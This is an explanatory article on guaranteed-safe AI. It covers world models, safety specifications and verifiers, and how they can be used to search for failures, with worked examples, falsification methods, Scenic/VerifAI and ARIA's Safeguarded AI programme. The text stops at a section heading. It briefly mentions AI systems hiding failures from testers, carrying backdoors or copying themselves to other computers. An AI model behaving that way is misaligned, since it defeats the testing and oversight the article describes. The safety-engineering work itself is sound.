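# Using the world models and specifications of guaranteed-safe AI to search for failures

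## What are the world model, the safety specification and the verifier?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for letting an AI system act only after a mathematical check has shown that its behaviour will stay within agreed limits. The check needs a model of the world, a written safety specification, and a procedure called the verifier that tests the AI's behaviour against both. Engineers have proved this for some software and some fairly simple machines, but perhaps nobody will ever prove it for the AI systems that matter most. Even without a proof, people might be able to use the model, the specification and the verifier to search, in simulation, for cases where the AI behaves unsafely.

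David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, set out the proposal in a position paper in May 2024. Several of them had been working on separate research agendas. They noticed how much these overlapped when they met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, co-author Ben Goldhaber said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. The paper therefore describes a family of approaches that share an architecture, though its authors disagree about how to build the parts.

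They share the aim of treating AI the way civil engineers treat bridges. Nora Ammann, another co-author, said in the same interview that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas an engineer today can quantify the chance that a particular bridge will fail under a given load. AI developers mostly test for bad behaviour and train it away when they find it. Ammann gave two reasons why such testing will never be exhaustive. First, an AI system might hide its failures from testers, or contain a backdoor that makes them very hard to trigger. Second, a powerful system changes the world once it is released, so it ends up in situations that no tester thought of.

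### Three parts and a gate

The policy under test is the rule an AI system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It might be a large neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking, or a short program that switches a heater on and off. The proposal does not depend on how the policy works internally.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions and outside events change the state of its environment. It is used to predict what could happen next under each action the system might take. Running the policy in the model from a starting state produces a trajectory, which is one complete course of events from that state to the end of the period studied. The same starting state can usually lead to many trajectories, because the policy controls only part of what happens.

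The world model is separate from the AI. A neural network that drives a car may well contain its own representation of traffic, but nobody knows exactly what it is, and the proposal does not require anyone to find out. The world model also does not have to cover everything. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers replaced it with an abstraction that used three extra springs. It has no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

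A safety specification is a precise statement of which courses of events are acceptable, written in terms of the world model. The model lets the specification restrict outcomes, which are what people care about, rather than only the AI's outputs, such as a particular command. For example, a specification can require that two cars never occupy the same stretch of road at the same time, or that the AI never end up with a copy of itself on another computer. Ammann expects most specifications to mark off regions of the state space that a system must not enter, which requires much less than writing down everything people value.

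Even modest rules are hard to write, though. Goldhaber gave an example on The Cognitive Revolution: a self-driving car should almost never cross a double yellow line, but it should when there is a person in the road.

The verifier determines how far the policy meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, it produces a proof certificate, which is a proof that other people can check without trusting whoever produced it. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take enormous effort. Co-author Steve Omohundro relies on that difference in a comment under Ammann's post: the AI would have to supply both a solution and a proof that it meets the specification, and humans would only have to check the proof.

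That gate is the gatekeeper, the arrangement that lets a policy act only if it has passed the verifier. ARIA (2024), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a programme built on the idea, mentions balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as possible uses. Driving is easier to picture. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, worked through it roughly as follows, and Goldhaber agreed with the sketch:

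- A black-box network looks at the camera images and proposes to accelerate and turn the wheel by some amount.
- The world model, here a Newtonian one with objects, positions and momenta, runs that proposal forward over a couple of time steps.
- The verifier compares the result with the specification, for instance a ceiling on sudden changes in the car's momentum.
- If everything stays within the limits, the car carries out the action. If not, it slows down or pulls over.

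The verifier generally returns a probability of harm, and the gate opens if that probability is below a threshold that somebody has to choose. Ammann wants the threshold and the wording of the specification to be chosen in public, and she sees this as one advantage of writing both down.

A gate that can refuse also needs a fallback. One design that Ammann describes, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller will still be able to return the system to safety a couple of steps from now, not that the advanced controller will keep it safe indefinitely. A monitor can add further protection by comparing what happens with what the world model predicted, and switching to the cautious controller when the two diverge. Another suggestion is to approve a policy for a limited period, after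 which operations stop or move to a safe mode unless the policy is approved again.

### Why the guarantee is only as good as the model

A typical guarantee is that, in the world model M, the probability that the policy π produces a trajectory violating the specification φ is at most ε. Ammann gives an example in which ε is 1%, where there is at most a 1% chance that the temperature of some subsystem will exceed 15°C during its operation. "Guaranteed" therefore does not mean zero failures, as Martinez Sune also pointed out in reply to a critic.

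Nothing in the formula refers to the real world. If M doesn't include ice, the proof about the car is still correct, but the real car can still skid on ice. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, made this point with the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal workings of the onboard software but not the physical landing. Ammann concedes that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but she replies that an inexact model can still support true conclusions if it is inexact in the right direction.

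A world model can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes the modeller knows the odds and can include them in the model. For example, years of maintenance records might show that a certain brake fails once in a thousand uses. If the modeller knows what could happen but has no defensible probability for it, the model lists the possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism.

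The difference affects the bound that a verifier reports. Suppose a warehouse robot would hit a shelf with probability 0.1% on a dry floor and 0.8% on a wet one, and nobody knows how often the floor will be wet. A verifier that treats the floor's condition as nondeterministic has to report the worst case, 0.8%. Averaging the two probabilities would give 0.45%, but that assumes the floor is wet half the time. More generally, the model defines a set of probability distributions over trajectories, and the bound has to hold for all of them.

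The most cautious kind of model is a sound overapproximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Ammann illustrates this with a temperature. Suppose a machine's casing cracks at 60 degrees. One model predicts that the machine will run at exactly 43 degrees, and another predicts only that it will run below 50. If the machine actually runs at 47, only the second, less precise prediction is correct. That prediction is also enough to prove that the casing will not crack, because the true temperature is among those the model allows, and all of those are below 60.

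The same reasoning works for whole trajectories. If the model's trajectories include all the real ones, and none of the model's trajectories violates the specification, then no real one does. So a proof doesn't have to depend on complete measurements of the starting conditions, although critics had thought it would. The model can start from a range of states that includes the true one.

A vague model that allows for too many possible outcomes will also rule out harmless things. Ammann suggests that one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and ruling out any pairing that could let the virus in. She notes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. With enough caution, the only policy that passes is one that does nothing, and Dalrymple has called this kind of paralysis the most likely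 way for the approach to fail.

### Three scales of rigour

The 2024 paper has a scale of rigor for each of the three parts. Higher levels would justify more confidence but are generally harder to reach.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit world model, and the developers' assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator that works but that nobody can interpret. Levels 2 and 3 use models of cause and effect, which people can test against the scientific literature or, better, audit in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world, which is feasible for very few useful specifications.

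Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in any context. The proposal does not depend on reaching level 7. For example, a rule that a power grid's frequency must stay within a certain band is far below level 7 but could be a sufficient specification for a grid controller.

The verifier scale, which runs from 0 to 10, matters most for searching for failures because most of its levels don't involve proof in the ordinary sense. Levels 1 to 7 are forms of testing and search, and only levels 8 to 10 are classed as giving strong guarantees.

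- **Level 0.** Nobody verifies anything.
- **Levels 1 to 5.** People or programs run the policy on particular cases and look for violations, with more rigour as the levels rise. What comes out is evidence about the policy, without a proof that covers the cases nobody ran.
- **Levels 6 and 7.** The verifier estimates the probability of failure, and there is a proof that the estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. Ammann points out the weakness: at any given moment the estimate may have missed a whole cluster of failures, so one cannot trust the number in hand, only that more computing will make it more trustworthy.
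- **Levels 8 to 10.** At levels 8 and 9 the verifier proves a sound bound, meaning that in the model the true probability of failure is definitely no higher than the stated figure, however long or short the computation. A yes-or-no proof, for instance that two subsystems will never run at the same time, leaves no probability to bound.

Levels 8 and above on this scale clearly count as "guaranteed safe", while levels 6 and 7 are borderline. The authors accept a proof of convergence as a weaker kind of quantitative guarantee when nothing better is available, and others who use the scale draw the line at slightly different points. Martinez Sune would count a procedure that computes a bound on the probability of failure if its rate of convergence is known, because one can then work out how far off the answer might still be. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) places the work ARIA wanted to fund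 at levels 7 to 9, and accepts estimates that are correct only in the limit provided they incorporate adversarial training, in which developers train a system against inputs chosen to make it fail. The weakest methods that meet ARIA's standard therefore already include a search for failures.

### Counterexamples and passed tests

Falsification means searching for a trajectory in which the policy violates the specification, without trying to show that none exists. A counterexample is a specific trajectory that such a search finds. For the car, it might be one where the policy turns across a cyclist's path at a particular junction, with the cyclist moving at a particular speed and the sun at a particular angle.

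Falsification is easier than proof because the claim "this policy never violates the specification" covers every trajectory the model allows, so a single violation refutes it. Testing ten thousand trajectories without finding a violation does not prove the claim, because the next trajectory might violate the specification. Testing amounts to a proof only when the model has so few trajectories that a computer can run them all. Models of anything interesting have far too many, and infinitely many if a quantity such as speed varies continuously.

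A counterexample is also easy to check. Anyone who has the model and the policy can replay the trajectory and see the violation, so it doesn't matter whether the search that found it was careful or lucky, or whether an untrusted AI ran it. When a search finds no violation, the strength of that evidence does depend on how good the search was.

A probabilistic claim, such as that the policy fails with probability at most 1%, allows for some failures, so one failing trajectory is not enough to refute it. The search has to find failing trajectories whose combined probability exceeds 1%. If the model is nondeterministic, the search only has to find one way of settling the open possibilities that puts the combined probability above the claimed bound. In the warehouse example, if the claimed bound were 0.5%, settling the floor's condition as wet would do this.

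## How can the same three parts be used to search for unsafe behaviour?

Searching for failures takes the same three parts as proving safety, but each part does a different job.

A search uses the world model as a simulator, running it forward one trajectory at a time, whereas a verifier that aims at a proof reasons about every trajectory the model allows, usually without running any of them. The search treats anything in the model that the policy doesn't control, such as a gust of wind, another driver's speed or a sensor error, as a disturbance, which it can set to any value the model permits. If the model lists several possibilities without probabilities, the search can pick the worst. If the model does give probabilities, the search can still choose freely, but readers will want to know how likely the chosen disturbances were, because a crash that requires five unlikely events in a row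 usually matters less than one that requires only a wet road.

The specification becomes a test that a program applies to each trajectory after the run. A pass or fail is enough to recognise a counterexample, but it doesn't show whether the latest attempt came closer to a violation than the one before. Most methods therefore use a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory meets the specification and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin by which the trajectory passes or fails.

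The verifier becomes a search engine that picks the starting state and disturbances to simulate next. Bugs matter less in this role than in verification, where they can lead the verifier to certify an unsafe policy. A bug in the search can only make it miss failures, because replaying a reported failure exposes any false alarm.

Several testing levels on the verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the position paper behind the proposal, search for unsafe behaviour in this way. At level 3, a program fills in a test template at random, and at level 4 it uses the system's responses to choose the next test. At level 5 it also inspects the system's internal states, and level 7 may include following gradients towards the inputs that look most dangerous.

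Engineers who test aircraft and cars were searching this way long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. They call this falsification of cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification alongside formal methods that compute every state a system can reach.

### The search problem

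Let s be a starting state and w a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step. Running the policy in the world model from s, under w, gives a trajectory τ(s, w). If φ is the specification and ρ is the robustness score, the problem is to

minimise ρ(φ, τ(s, w)) over every s and w that the model allows.

The search can stop at the first pair with a score below zero, even if that score isn't the true minimum, because the pair is a counterexample.

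*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from two related tasks. One is to find the most likely failure, the failing w with the highest probability. The other is to estimate how often the policy fails, which is needed to check a claim such as "at most 1%". To find the most likely failure, the survey describes a cost that equals the ordinary score if the trajectory is safe and minus the probability of w if it fails. A search that minimises this cost looks first for any failure, and then for a more probable one.

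Scores often come from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit, and the score is the distance to that limit. If a temperature must stay at or below 60 degrees and it is now 47, the score is 13. Longer requirements follow a few rules:

- "Not A" has minus the score of A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two scores. "A or B" has the higher.
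- "Always A", over some period, has the lowest score that A has at any moment in the period.
- "Eventually A" has the highest score that A has at any moment in the period.

The rules can be applied inside one another. Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft are never within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Suppose at some moment they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 250 vertically. "Less than 500 feet" is true by 200 and "less than 100 feet" is false by 150, so "and" gives −150 and "not" turns this into +150. The aircraft are safe at that moment because of their vertical separation, and the score is the amount by which that separation exceeds the 100-foot minimum. "Always" then takes the lowest score over the whole flight.

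A score can also distinguish two runs that look almost identical. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. One throttle pattern gets the car to 119.6, for a score of about 0.4. Keeping the throttle fully open gets it to 120.2, for a score of about −0.2. The first run passes, but its score is low enough that similar throttle patterns are worth trying.

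The throttle can change at every instant, so a search over all possible inputs would have infinitely many numbers to choose. Engineers usually pick values at a few evenly spaced moments, called control points, and let the simulator interpolate. The car example has seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so the search chooses ten numbers. This simplification can hide failures. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) describes a toy system that fails only if its input jumps from low to high between times 0.51 and 0.55. A coarse grid has no control point in that interval, so no search over the grid can find the failure. The paper's method starts with constant inputs, gradually adds control points, and searches over their times as well as their values.

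### A battery with a late meter

A small example shows how much the score can help. A battery starts with a charge of 5. Each hour, the policy chooses an amount a to add, and demand removes an amount d, which is 1, 2 or 3. The policy's meter runs an hour late, so it shows 5 in the first hour and, after that, the charge from an hour earlier. The policy sets a = 2 if the reading is at least 4, and a = 3 otherwise. The specification requires the charge to stay at 3 or more for three hours, so the score is the lowest hourly charge minus 3.

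Suppose demand is 3 every hour. The charge falls to 4 after one hour and 3 after two. In the third hour the meter still shows 4, so the policy adds only 2, and the charge falls to 2, which gives a score of −1. An up-to-date meter would have shown 3, and the policy would have added 3 and kept the charge at 3.

If demand 3 has probability 0.1 each hour, independently, this sequence has probability 0.001. It is the only one of the 27 possible sequences that violates the specification, so random simulation would take 1,000 runs on average to find a violation.

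A greedy search is much faster. It starts from a demand of 2 in every hour, tries each of the three values in the first hour, keeps the one with the lowest score, and then does the same for the second and third hours.

| Run | Demand | Charge after each hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 5 | 1 |
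| 5 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | −1 |

The procedure needs nine runs, two of which are repeats that a better program would skip. If each run returned only a pass or fail, the procedure would make no progress, because the first eight runs all pass and would give no basis for choosing a demand of 3 in the first hour over a demand of 1.

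With 27 sequences, a program can also check them all, and if a policy passed every one, this would prove it safe for three hours. Over 24 hours there are 3^24 sequences, or about 2.8 × 10^11, which would take about nine years to check at a thousand simulations a second.

### When the score misleads the search

The battery's score falls a little with each step towards the failure. Real scores are often less helpful.

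Sometimes the score stays the same while the behaviour gets better or worse. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote formal versions of 19 driving rules, including one that the car must stay on the drivable part of the road. They first measured a violation by how much of the car's area was off the road. That area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they added a term for the car's distance from the road. A search for a first violation has the same problem while the car is still on the road, because the area off the road is zero whether the car is in the middle of its lane or about to hit the kerb.

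Combining quantities with different units also causes problems. Suppose a car must keep both its engine speed and its road speed under a limit, and the current margins are 400 revolutions per minute and 5 kilometres per hour. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives a score of 5, the smaller number. The engine could then get much closer to its limit without changing the score. Rescaling helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that it requires the range of each quantity, which testers may not know in advance.

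Even the wording of a specification affects the search. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) consider the rule that a car in third gear or lower must stay below 50 km/h, and otherwise below 200. An engineer could write this as "(low gear and below 50) or (not low gear and below 200)", or as the logically equivalent "if low gear then below 50, and if not low gear then below 200". When a car in second gear speeds up from 45 to 49, the first version's score stays at 1, because it is limited by the car being only one gear inside the "third or lower" range. The second version's score falls from 5 to 1, which shows that accelerating brings the car closer to a violation. Both versions agree on which trajectories are violations, so a proof could use either one, but a search does much better with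 the second.

Eddeland and colleagues also tried a score that adds up the margins over time instead of using only the margin at the worst moment. Which score worked better depended on both the model and the specification.

### How the search engine chooses

A detailed driving simulation can take a minute or more, so researchers usually compare search methods by how many simulations they need. Random sampling, the baseline, doesn't use the score, so misleading scores can't affect it. But it is slow when failures are rare, as the battery example shows.

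**Bayesian optimisation** tries to make good use of each run by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untried disturbance, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. In the version by Silvetti and colleagues, the program spreads candidate points over the search space, computes each one's probability of having a negative score, and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A point can be worth trying because its predicted score is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators with perhaps a dozen numbers to choose. It works poorly with hundreds of numbers, because a few dozen runs cover too little of so large a space, and with scores that jump abruptly, because the usual Gaussian processes assume that nearby points have similar scores.

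In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) train one neural network to predict a test's score and another to produce tests with low predicted scores. They retrain both as simulation results come in. They warn that the search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the test raises its score even though a failure exists elsewhere.

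**Cross-entropy and evolutionary methods** work with populations of tests. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of disturbances from a broad probability distribution, keeps the ones with the lowest scores, shifts the distribution towards them, and repeats. Evolutionary methods change and recombine the most promising tests. These methods don't need the score to be smooth, but they need many simulations and tend to settle on the first kind of failure they find.

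*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) addresses the second problem by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds. The method divides the range of each disturbance into buckets and scores each bucket by the share of its tests that were counterexamples, plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / T), where t is the number of tests so far and T is the number from that bucket. Suppose that after 100 tests one bucket has produced 10 counterexamples in 50 tests, and another has produced none in 4. The first scores 0.20 + 0.43 = 0.63 and the second 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the next test comes from the second. In the paper's experiments, this method found slightly fewer counterexamples than the cross-entropy method, but more varied ones. Because it chooses a bucket for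 each disturbance separately, past results guide it less when a failure needs an unusual combination of values that are harmless individually.

**Adaptive stress testing** searches for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the actions are the disturbances, chosen one step at a time. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the usual reward favours likely disturbances and, if the run ends without a failure, subtracts the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failing.

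These two parts of the reward can conflict. In the battery example, suppose demands of 1 and 2 each have probability 0.45, and the reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability. The sequence 3, 3, 3 causes a failure, so it has no penalty and its total reward is 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. The sequence 2, 2, 2 gets 3 × ln 0.45 = −2.4 before the penalty, and its lowest charge is 5, which is 3 units from a violation. With a penalty of 1 per unit, its total is −5.4, which is higher than −6.9, so the program would learn to avoid the failure it is supposed to find. With a penalty of 2 per unit, 3, 3, 3 has the highest reward of all 27 sequences. In a real system, nobody knows the right penalty per unit beforehand.

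Reinforcement learning is most useful when a failure takes a long series of disturbances, each depending on what has happened so far. It works poorly when the reward comes only at the end of a very long run, and because it searches for the most likely failure, it may keep finding variations of the same one. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a version that controls a closed simulator through the seed of its random-number generator.

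Step-by-step search can also avoid repeating work. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) borrows methods that robots use to plan a path around obstacles. The search extends partial trajectories a bit at a time, so two tests that begin the same way can share that part of the simulation. This requires a simulator that can stop and resume from a saved state.

**Gradients** are available if the simulator is differentiable, meaning that it can compute how a small change in each input would change the outcome. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes simulators that do this for a policy's actions, and the same calculation works for disturbances. One backward pass through the simulation shows how to adjust every disturbance to lower the score, even with thousands of disturbances. A black-box method would need at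 least one extra simulation per disturbance to get the same information.

However, gradients do not capture jumps. The battery policy adds either 2 or 3, so a slight change in the reading almost never changes what it does, and the gradient through the policy is zero. A gradient can show that higher demand drains the battery, but not that a late reading keeps the policy on the wrong setting. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) predicts that gradient guidance will be ineffective for the same reason on a requirement about gear changes, where the robustness score is flat. The scoring rules for "always" and "and" also pass on a gradient from only the worst moment and the worst part of the specification. Smooth approximations of these rules spread the gradient across more moments and parts, but make the score slightly inaccurate.

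**Language models** can use information that all these methods ignore. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and its last ten attempts, each with its score and the moment that determined it. A numerical optimiser doesn't use the names of the simulated car's ten inputs, but the language model can infer from the word "throttle" which ones to increase, so for some requirements it found a violation on its first try every time. Names help most when the system fails for the reason an engineer would guess. For four of the 21 requirements, the method found no violation within its budget of 100 simulations.

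**Solvers** come closest to the verifier of the original proposal. They try to prove the specification, and if they fail, they can often return the case that broke the proof. In the battery example, an engineer could use a solver to try to prove that a charge of at least 3 is still at least 3 an hour later, whatever the late reading. The solver might return a battery that held 10 an hour ago and holds 3 now. The policy reads 10 and adds 2, demand takes 3, and the charge falls to 2. But a battery can't drop from 10 to 3 in an hour, because the policy always adds at least 2 and demand takes at most 3, so the charge never falls by more than 1. If the engineer adds that fact and tries again, the only case left is a battery that held 4 an hour ago and holds 3 now, which is the situation after two hours of heavy demand.

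A solver can also check all 2.8 × 10^11 sequences without going through them one by one. What the battery does next depends only on its last two charges, which form at most about a hundred different pairs over 24 hours, so checking those pairs covers every sequence. But the number of states grows very quickly as a system gets larger, and for many realistic systems no general procedure can determine whether unsafe behaviour is possible. A solver that runs out of time may return neither a proof nor a counterexample.

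One way round this is to give the solver a simpler system. The tool in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) uses simulation results to build a small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that imitates the simulator. A program called a model checker then searches all the automaton's possible behaviour for a violation. If it finds one, the tool replays it in the simulator. If the violation does not occur there, the automaton was wrong and the tool corrects it. If the model checker finds nothing, the tool compares the automaton with the simulator on further tests, concentrating on inputs with low robustness scores. A final result of "no violation" can still be wrong, because these tests may miss a difference between the automaton and the simulator.

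### Training on counterexamples

Counterexamples are also useful for training. The basic loop is to search for failures, train the policy on them, and search again, since the new policy may fail in new ways.

The battery policy is simple enough for an engineer to repair by hand. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes the policy add 3 whenever the late reading is 4 or less. Replaying demand 3, 3, 3 now gives charges of 4, 3 and 3. In this case the repair also has a short proof. The charge falls by at most 1 an hour, so if the late reading is 5 or more, the current charge is at least 4 and will be at least 3 after the next hour. If the reading is 4 or less, the policy adds 3, which covers any demand. The charge therefore never drops below 3, over 24 hours or any other period.

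A repair can fit the counterexample too closely. Suppose the engineer had left the threshold unchanged and added one unit of charge in the third hour. That policy would pass the replay and all the other three-hour tests, but it would still let the charge fall to 2 in a later period of heavy demand. A neural network can learn the equivalent of this patch without anyone noticing.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to use the failures of networks that recognise objects. The toolkit collects counterexamples in an error table, with a column for each feature of the scene. Developers can retrain the network on a random sample from the table or on a group of similar failures. They can also analyse which features tend to vary together in the failures, and use this to generate new examples. Search methods guided by the score quickly produce many similar counterexamples,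 while sampling without feedback gives more varied training data.

Retraining can teach a policy to exploit errors in the simulator. The risk is greatest when the simulator is a neural network trained only on good behaviour. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in all 80 test runs in a physics simulator. The learned simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of runs, so a search for falls inside them would have found almost none.

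### Scenic and VerifAI

Researchers at Berkeley and their collaborators have built a working version of the whole arrangement. Scenic is a programming language for describing environments, and VerifAI is a toolkit that searches them for failures. Sanjit Seshia, who helped to develop both, also co-wrote the 2024 position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, which names Scenic as one way to write a world model for self-driving cars.

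A Scenic program describes a kind of situation and leaves the details open. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the program picks a four-way junction from a map and sends the car under test straight across while another car approaches. The test car brakes when anything comes within its safety distance. The other car's speed can be anywhere from 7 to 10 metres per second, the safety distance from 10 to 20 metres, and the braking force from half to full. Scenic's random choices and VerifAI's search set these details differently for each run, so a page of code can generate any number of variations.

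VerifAI needs the system under test, the environment model and a property to check, which correspond to the policy, the world model and the specification. Its samplers do the job of the search engine. A search then goes round a loop:

1. A sampler chooses a value for each open detail, such as the other car's speed.
2. A driving simulator sets up the scene and runs it, with the policy in control of the test car.
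3. A monitor computes the robustness score of the resulting trajectory.
4. VerifAI records the run, and puts it in the error table if it is a counterexample.
5. The sampler uses the score to choose the next values.

The user can swap the sampler without changing anything else. The 2019 version offered cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation, along with methods that ignore the score, such as random sampling and Halton sequences (which spread tests evenly over the space). Viswanadha and colleagues added the bandit method and the ability to run several simulations at once.

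The search varies meaningful features of the scene, such as positions and colours, and the simulator turns them into camera images. This is far easier than searching over millions of pixels, and each counterexample is a recognisable traffic situation. But the search can only vary features that somebody thought to list. In one test, Dreossi and colleagues found that a network failed to detect traffic cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. They could find this only because the car's colour was one of the variables.

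Driving also involves many rules at once, some more important than others. VerifAI records their priorities in a rulebook. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of less important rules, and add up the weights of the rules a trajectory breaks. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. The search can then look for serious violations first, without combining collisions, lane discipline and comfort into a single margin.

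The Scenic program is readable, but it is only part of the world model. The simulator supplies the physics and the images, and VerifAI treats it as a black box. This lets engineers use whatever simulator they already have, but it leaves little to base a proof on. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by splitting the system into components. It proves what it can about some of them in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tests others in simulations generated from a Scenic program. It uses those simulations to bound the probability of failure, which the paper notes that falsification alone cannot do.

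## How much of the Safeguarded AI programme was about search and how much about proof?

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research agency ARIA, began with proof, whereas work on Scenic and VerifAI began with testing and added proofs later. The programme set out to build AI systems with proven limits on the harm they could do, and searching for failures was one of its methods. It has a total budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA has changed the plan a great deal since 2024, and the changes affected search and proof differently.

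### The case against testing

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, began from the view that testing is not enough. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, criticises two common methods. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to an AI model, sample its answers, and release it if the share of unsafe answers is low enough. An unsafe answer reveals a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence about questions that nobody asked. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly, and there are even more ways to do that than there are possible questions. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, but this takes a lot of their time and they can't try everything.

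Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe trajectory starting from C is at most p.

Here C is one set of starting conditions and I is an infinite family of plausible ones. As with the warehouse robot's wet floor, the guarantee depends on the worst case, not the average. A delivery drone that flies safely in 999 kinds of weather and always crashes in one other would pass an evaluation that tries each kind once and allows 1% failures, but it would not meet the guarantee.

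These objections apply only partly to a search through a world model. A program can run the search without a skilled person at each step, so the objection about human time mostly doesn't apply. A search also looks for the worst case instead of averaging, so it has a better chance of finding the bad weather in the drone example. But it can't try infinitely many conditions either, so Dalrymple's main objection still applies.

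The guarantee had a political purpose too. Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists worldwide that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible within 15 years, and could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI during that time. Countries and companies might then agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. Dalrymple put little weight on tests that found no failures, so testing alone could hardly have supported that agreement.

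### Where search appears in the plan

The first version of the thesis, from February 2024, limited the machine-learning work to sound bounds on the probability of harm. After public comments, Dalrymple widened the scope to levels 7 to 9 of the verifier scale. This allowed estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided they incorporate adversarial training.

At level 7, search is a step in verification, because the safety figure depends on it. Suppose nobody knows the positions of 20 switches in an electricity grid, which gives 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. A neural network estimates the probability of a blackout for a given combination, and an adversarial search looks for the combination with the highest estimate. If the search tries 5,000 combinations and misses the worst one, the reported probability is too low, and the gatekeeper may let an unsafe controller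 through.

The plan used search or counterexamples in three other places:

- **Training.** Dalrymple lists counterexample-guided reinforcement learning, in which the verifier's counterexamples join the ordinary simulated runs in the training data.
- **Proof checking.** The software that stores world models and checks proofs should return a counterexample or a helpful error message when a proof is invalid.
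- **The user interface.** People should be able to look through sample trajectories, red-team the system, and write new specifications when they find that the old ones fall short. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call for this work, mentions everything from spot checks to "more comprehensive red-teaming".

A counterexample to a proof doesn't have to be an example of unsafe behaviour. In the battery example, the solver returned a case where the charge dropped from 10 to 3 in an hour. No real battery under that policy could have done this, so the counterexample revealed a gap in the argument. A programme can therefore produce many counterexamples while working on a proof without finding a new way for the AI to fail.

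Dalrymple also planned a fallback in case ordinary proofs were too hard to find. The programme would explore certificates that record a randomised calculation, using a method proven to approach the right answer or to be probably close to it. A program checks each certificate by confirming that the random numbers match a public source and that every step followed the rules. This makes it harder for a developer to repeat the calculation until it gives a flattering answer. The calculation estimates how often the policy fails, so it is different from falsification, which produces a particular failure.

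### ARIA cancels the machine-learning strand

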